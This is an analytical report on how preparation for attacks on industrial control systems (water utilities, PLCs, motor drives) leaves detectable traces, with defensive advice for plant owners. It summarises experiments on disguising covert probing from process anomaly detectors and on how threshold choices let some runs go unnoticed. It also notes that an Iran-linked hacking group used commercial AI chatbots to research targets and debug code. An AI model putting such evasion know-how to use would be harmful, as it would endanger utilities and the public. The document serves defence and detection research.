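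## Which traces preparation leaves for defenders

Besides paying for a replica or a simulation, attackers risk somebody noticing their preparation. It can leave traces with equipment suppliers, in a plant's computer network, in the process itself, in public malware collections and at AI companies. Different people see each of these traces. A supplier may wonder about an order, but only a plant's own staff can notice that a motor briefly changed speed for no apparent reason.

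Someone also has to recognise the trace in time. In most documented cases, investigators recognised it months after the preparation, and sometimes only after an attack.

### Equipment and rented servers

A full replica seems hard to hide, because someone has to obtain and house the machinery. But it is still unclear how the developers of the Triton malware got the hardware and software for their tests, and the accounts of Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts don't mention a purchase that warned anyone beforehand.

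Sales of ordinary controllers are hard to screen because almost all buyers are honest. Suppose one of 10,000 buyers is preparing an attack, and a screening programme flags 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of honest buyers. It will probably flag the attacker, along with about 100 honest buyers. Screening would work better for uranium centrifuges, which have far fewer innocent buyers, but the United States didn't need to buy any because it already had Libya's.

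The closest documented case is that of CyberAv3ngers, a hacking group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), security researchers at Unit 42 found that the group had spent 18 months building up a fleet of rented servers with commercial engineering software. It had leased some of them more than two years before the US government's public warning.

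ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) counts more than 65 machines rented from six European hosting companies. One of the machines gained tools for another family of industrial products each month from March to June 2026.

The hosting companies therefore had records of the preparation very early, but a rented server with engineering software on it is not suspicious in itself. Unit 42 did not publish a full account until 30 November 2026, after the group had tampered with controllers. The group also used such servers to connect to its targets, which an attacker who only ran simulations would not need to do.

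### Stolen engineering files

A controller's project file contains its program and settings. An intruder can learn from the file which output starts which pump and what reading sets off an alarm, but not how worn the pump is.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies, describes intruders who copied such files from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The intruders then changed or deleted parts of the programs and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic.

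When the agencies published the advisory on 7 April 2026, the group had been disrupting controllers since at least March. The advisory links some of the internet addresses it lists to the group from January 2025, 14 months before the first known disruptions. A plant that kept connection logs might therefore have had evidence that early, but it would not have known which addresses to look for.

Sources disagree about when the public learned of the thefts. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) says that the advisory's 22 July update was the first to document them, but Kaspersky ICS CERT already mentions them in its summary of the April alert. The warning about stolen files therefore came either four days or almost four months before a wave of attacks on American water utilities began on 26 July.

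However, the thefts may have had little to do with that wave. Tenable reports that the July attackers targeted different Rockwell models and locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Those changes don't require a project file. Officials had not named a culprit by August, but Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, calls the attacks Iranian and says they took months to prepare.

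Other groups have collected files, with no known attack so far. *Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of its findings for 2025, describes two that the company calls Azurite and Voltzite. Both took alarm data and configuration files from engineering workstations, and Dragos says Voltzite was specifically investigating which conditions would make a process shut down. Anyone planning to damage equipment needs to know when the protection system will act, but so does someone who only wants to trigger a shutdown.

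Dragos overstates when it calls the information that Azurite took "only useful for disrupting operations", since a competitor could also learn something from a plant's configuration. But such thefts are a better warning than a purchase, because they reveal which plant interests the intruder.

### Probing a live plant

Some probing only reads a device's identity or current measurements. Dragos reported in February 2026 that a group called Kamacite had scanned American industrial devices from March to July 2025, in combinations that make up whole control loops, including operator screens, motor drives and meters.

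Kamacite's scanning stood out because of the devices it targeted, but most scanning is harder to interpret. Kaspersky ICS CERT summarises a study of traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, between September and November 2025. Unknown parties contacted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. They sent more than 235,000 requests to read stored values, but only 175 requests for detailed device identification, all from six addresses. More than 3,000 attempts to change values came from a single address. Filtering for the rarer requests gives defenders a much shorter list, but it doesn't show who is preparing an attack.

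An intruder who wants to learn how a process responds to changes may have to disturb it, because a plant's routine data can reveal little about this. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, looked for signs of such disturbances in 30 incidents at water facilities over 11 years. They found intruders who stayed in a network for a long time or altered settings, but no definitive proof that anyone had systematically measured a plant's behaviour. They think it is more likely that investigators miss such activity than that it is rare. However, they offer little evidence for this, and an intruder can have many other reasons to stay in a network.

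In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints*, Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues (2026) tested on real hardware whether defenders could notice such probing. They used a small electric motor running at constant speed, with a Siemens controller and drive. A computer inserted into the cable between controller and drive made brief changes to the motor's speed to measure how the motor responded. After the first round, it used the results to disguise how the next changes appeared in the speed readings.

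Two detection programs checked the readings that reached the controller. One compares the recent pattern of readings with normal operation, and the other adds up small deviations until they exceed a limit.

| Probing | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| First round, before the intruder had a model | 5 of 5 |
| Small changes, disguised with a model | 0 of 10 |
| Larger changes, disguised with a model | 20 of 20 |

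The first round used the smallest changes, but its score on the pattern detector was still 88 times the alarm threshold. Mattos and colleagues conclude that an intruder at a steady plant could not have obtained a first model this way without being noticed. They also tried more complex models for disguising a later attack, but none worked better than the simple one.

The ten misses depended on the detectors' thresholds, which had to be high enough to avoid alarms when the motor's speed briefly overshoots at start-up. If start-up were excluded, the pattern detector's threshold could fall from about 340 to about 2.2. The missed runs had average scores of 119 and 134, more than 50 times the lower threshold. Excluding start-up would leave a period without monitoring after each restart, unless the detector can recognise a start-up.

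The experiment covered one motor at one speed, and a noisier process would probably make detection harder. It also represents an otherwise steady plant. Where operators often change the set points, intruders can learn from those changes without making any of their own. But someone had to put a computer into the cable, and a technician could find the computer.

### Test samples in malware collections

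Developers, victims and researchers upload suspicious files to public collections, so unfinished malware can turn up there before anyone uses it. A recent example is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water systems. Darktrace published its analysis almost ten months after the first known sample appeared. This was still early in the sense that no working version is known, but the malware may never have been part of a serious plan.

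Better malware was discovered too late, about two decades too late in the case of fast16. In another case described by Kaspersky ICS CERT, samples of a program that erases data appeared just as reports emerged of attacks on Venezuela's energy and utilities sector.

This source of warnings becomes less useful as attackers rely more on ordinary engineering software. IntelFusions reports that CyberAv3ngers needed no custom malware to tamper with controllers, so there was none to upload. A virus scanner would not flag a process model either, because the model consists of the same equations a student or plant engineer would write.

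Researchers occasionally find the developers' own files, as with Expedition Cloud. Kaspersky also found the source code of a hacking group called BO Team while investigating the group's servers. Such finds can reveal a great deal, but they depend on luck and the developers' carelessness.

### Commercial AI services

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see customers' requests and link those made from one account over several months. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research targets and debug code, according to Tenable. The disclosure came after the group's campaign against water controllers, which began in late 2023, and about 17 months before the disruptions of March 2026. It showed that the group was still interested in industrial targets, but it evidently did not prevent the later attacks.

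The Mexican water utility case also left detailed records of what the AI models did, but investigators used them to reconstruct the intrusion afterwards.

Both cases involved help with hacking, which an AI company can look for. Help with process modelling would be harder to recognise because it looks like ordinary engineering. A request becomes more suspicious if the same user uploads a utility's project file and asks about breaking into the utility's network, but the company would still have to find out whether the user works there. The company has no records of AI models that people run on their own computers.

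### How simulation changes the traces

Simulation removes some traces of preparation, but not all. The table compares a replica, a generic simulation, and a simulation fitted to a particular plant.

| Trace | Replica | Generic simulation | Simulation of one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment purchases | Often | Few or none | Perhaps one controller |
| Physical test site | Yes | No | No |
| Theft of plant files | Usually | Not needed | Usually |
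| Disturbance of the live plant | If the replica leaves questions open | Likely, if the attacker wants to check the model | Possible, if the records are uninformative |
| Use of AI services | Optional | Optional | Optional |

A government or a supplier might see the first two traces. Most of the others appear at the target, so simulation shifts part of the work of detecting preparation from intelligence agencies to plant owners.

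If an attacker prepares with a simulation instead of a physical replica, the chance that anyone notices depends on the plant's owner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has a 20 percent chance of noticing the purchases or test site for a replica, and the owner has a 30 percent chance of noticing the theft of files. If the two are independent, somebody notices the preparation 44 percent of the time. With a simulation, only the 30 percent remains. If the attacker doesn't trust the simulation and tries something on the live plant, the total rises to 65 percent if the owner catches half of such trials, but only to about 34 percent if the owner catches one in 20. The Triton attackers may well have run such a live trial.

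A poor model can also expose an attacker during the attack. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues simulated intruders who change a process and use a model of it to remove the change from the readings. Any error in the model leaves part of the change in the readings. If the level in a tank rises by 1 m and the model is 5 percent off, 5 cm of the rise still appears on the operators' screens. Operators can easily see this if the sensor normally fluctuates by 1 cm, but perhaps not if it fluctuates by 10 cm.

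In their 10,201 simulated attacks, the intruders' model was off by up to 10 percent. Larger errors and larger changes to the process made detection more likely. The pattern detector, the same kind as in the motor experiment, was more consistent than the one that adds up deviations. The test made the defenders' task easier by setting thresholds just above the highest score in attack-free runs, which guaranteed no false alarms. It also helped the intruders, whose model had the right form and time delay and was wrong only by a constant factor. A generic model that left out a float switch would be wrong in a different way, and often by much more.

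### Public documents and standard equipment

An attacker might avoid leaving traces at the target by using public information. Mattos and colleagues unintentionally give this idea some support, since they never needed access to a plant because other researchers had already published a model fitted to data from a working water treatment plant. Manufacturers' manuals are also public, and many plants use the same controllers.

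The July attacks on water utilities support it more strongly. Someone disrupted utilities in a reported 12 or more states by changing passwords and addresses, which works the same way at every site with the same controller. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure that led one utility near Atlanta to tell its 300,000 customers to boil their water. An attacker satisfied with such results needs almost no information about the individual plant.

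The argument is much weaker for damage to machinery. The published treatment model relates one chemical dose to one measurement and doesn't cover alarms, equipment strength or any changes the owner has made since. Tenable's list of the July effects includes no destroyed machines.

The intruders in the FBI advisory already had the manufacturers' software and were attacking standard controllers, yet they copied the project files. The copying alone doesn't prove that they studied the files, because anyone who wants to edit a controller's program will usually copy it first. At one victim, though, the altered program kept the logic that the rest of the plant depended on and overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. Whoever wrote it had evidently worked out what the parts of the original program did.

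### What plant owners can do

The first step is to protect the engineering files. The agencies advise owners to take controllers off the public internet and put any remote access behind a secure gateway. Tenable cites an April 2026 count of 5,219 Rockwell devices that anyone could reach online, about three quarters of them in the United States. Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program. Owners should check the program before they turn the switch, because turning it would also lock in any changes an intruder has already made. They should keep copies of the correct program offline and compare them with what is running.

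Copies of the files also exist at contractors and equipment suppliers, so protecting the plant's own network isn't enough to prevent theft. A theft deserves an investigation even if production continues normally. The owner may then be able to make the stolen information less useful by changing the plant, much as Iran's changes to its cascades would have defeated Stuxnet's pressure attack.

Plant owners also have reason to restrict access to the historian's records of start-ups, faults and shutdowns more tightly than to ordinary readings, because those records are among the most useful for fitting a model. An engineer investigating a fault usually needs a few signals over a few days, so if an account copies several years of data from the whole plant, someone should call the account holder and ask why.

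Unexplained changes in the process are the hardest trace to interpret, because most come from ordinary faults. In Dragos' incident work, 30 percent of cases began with an operational problem that the owner couldn't explain, but 82 percent of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a security investigation. Only 46 percent of its assessments found adequate monitoring of the industrial network. Dragos sells such monitoring, and its clients may not be typical. Still, written criteria cost little. For example, a plant could require a security check whenever a set point has changed and nobody on the shift knows who changed it.

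Operators can also monitor how vulnerable the process is at a given moment. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated reactor that overflows 34 hours after an attack begins, without triggering a standard detector. The paper's method calculates whether a hidden attack could push the process from its present state into an unsafe one. In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman plant, it gave warnings well before damage could occur. Staff can use these warnings to decide when to look more closely and save evidence, though a warning doesn't mean that an attack is under way. The method requires a good model of the plant, which takes effort to build, but the owner is better placed to build one than an intruder.

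Some protection works even if nobody notices the preparation. CSA Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* warns that attackers typically target the electronic systems that shut a plant down in an emergency. A mechanical relief valve has no program to steal or change. But each mechanical safeguard prevents only certain kinds of damage, and working relief valves did not save the compressors at the Israeli food plant. Engineers therefore have to ask what could destroy each expensive machine, and whether anything that doesn't depend on a computer would prevent it.
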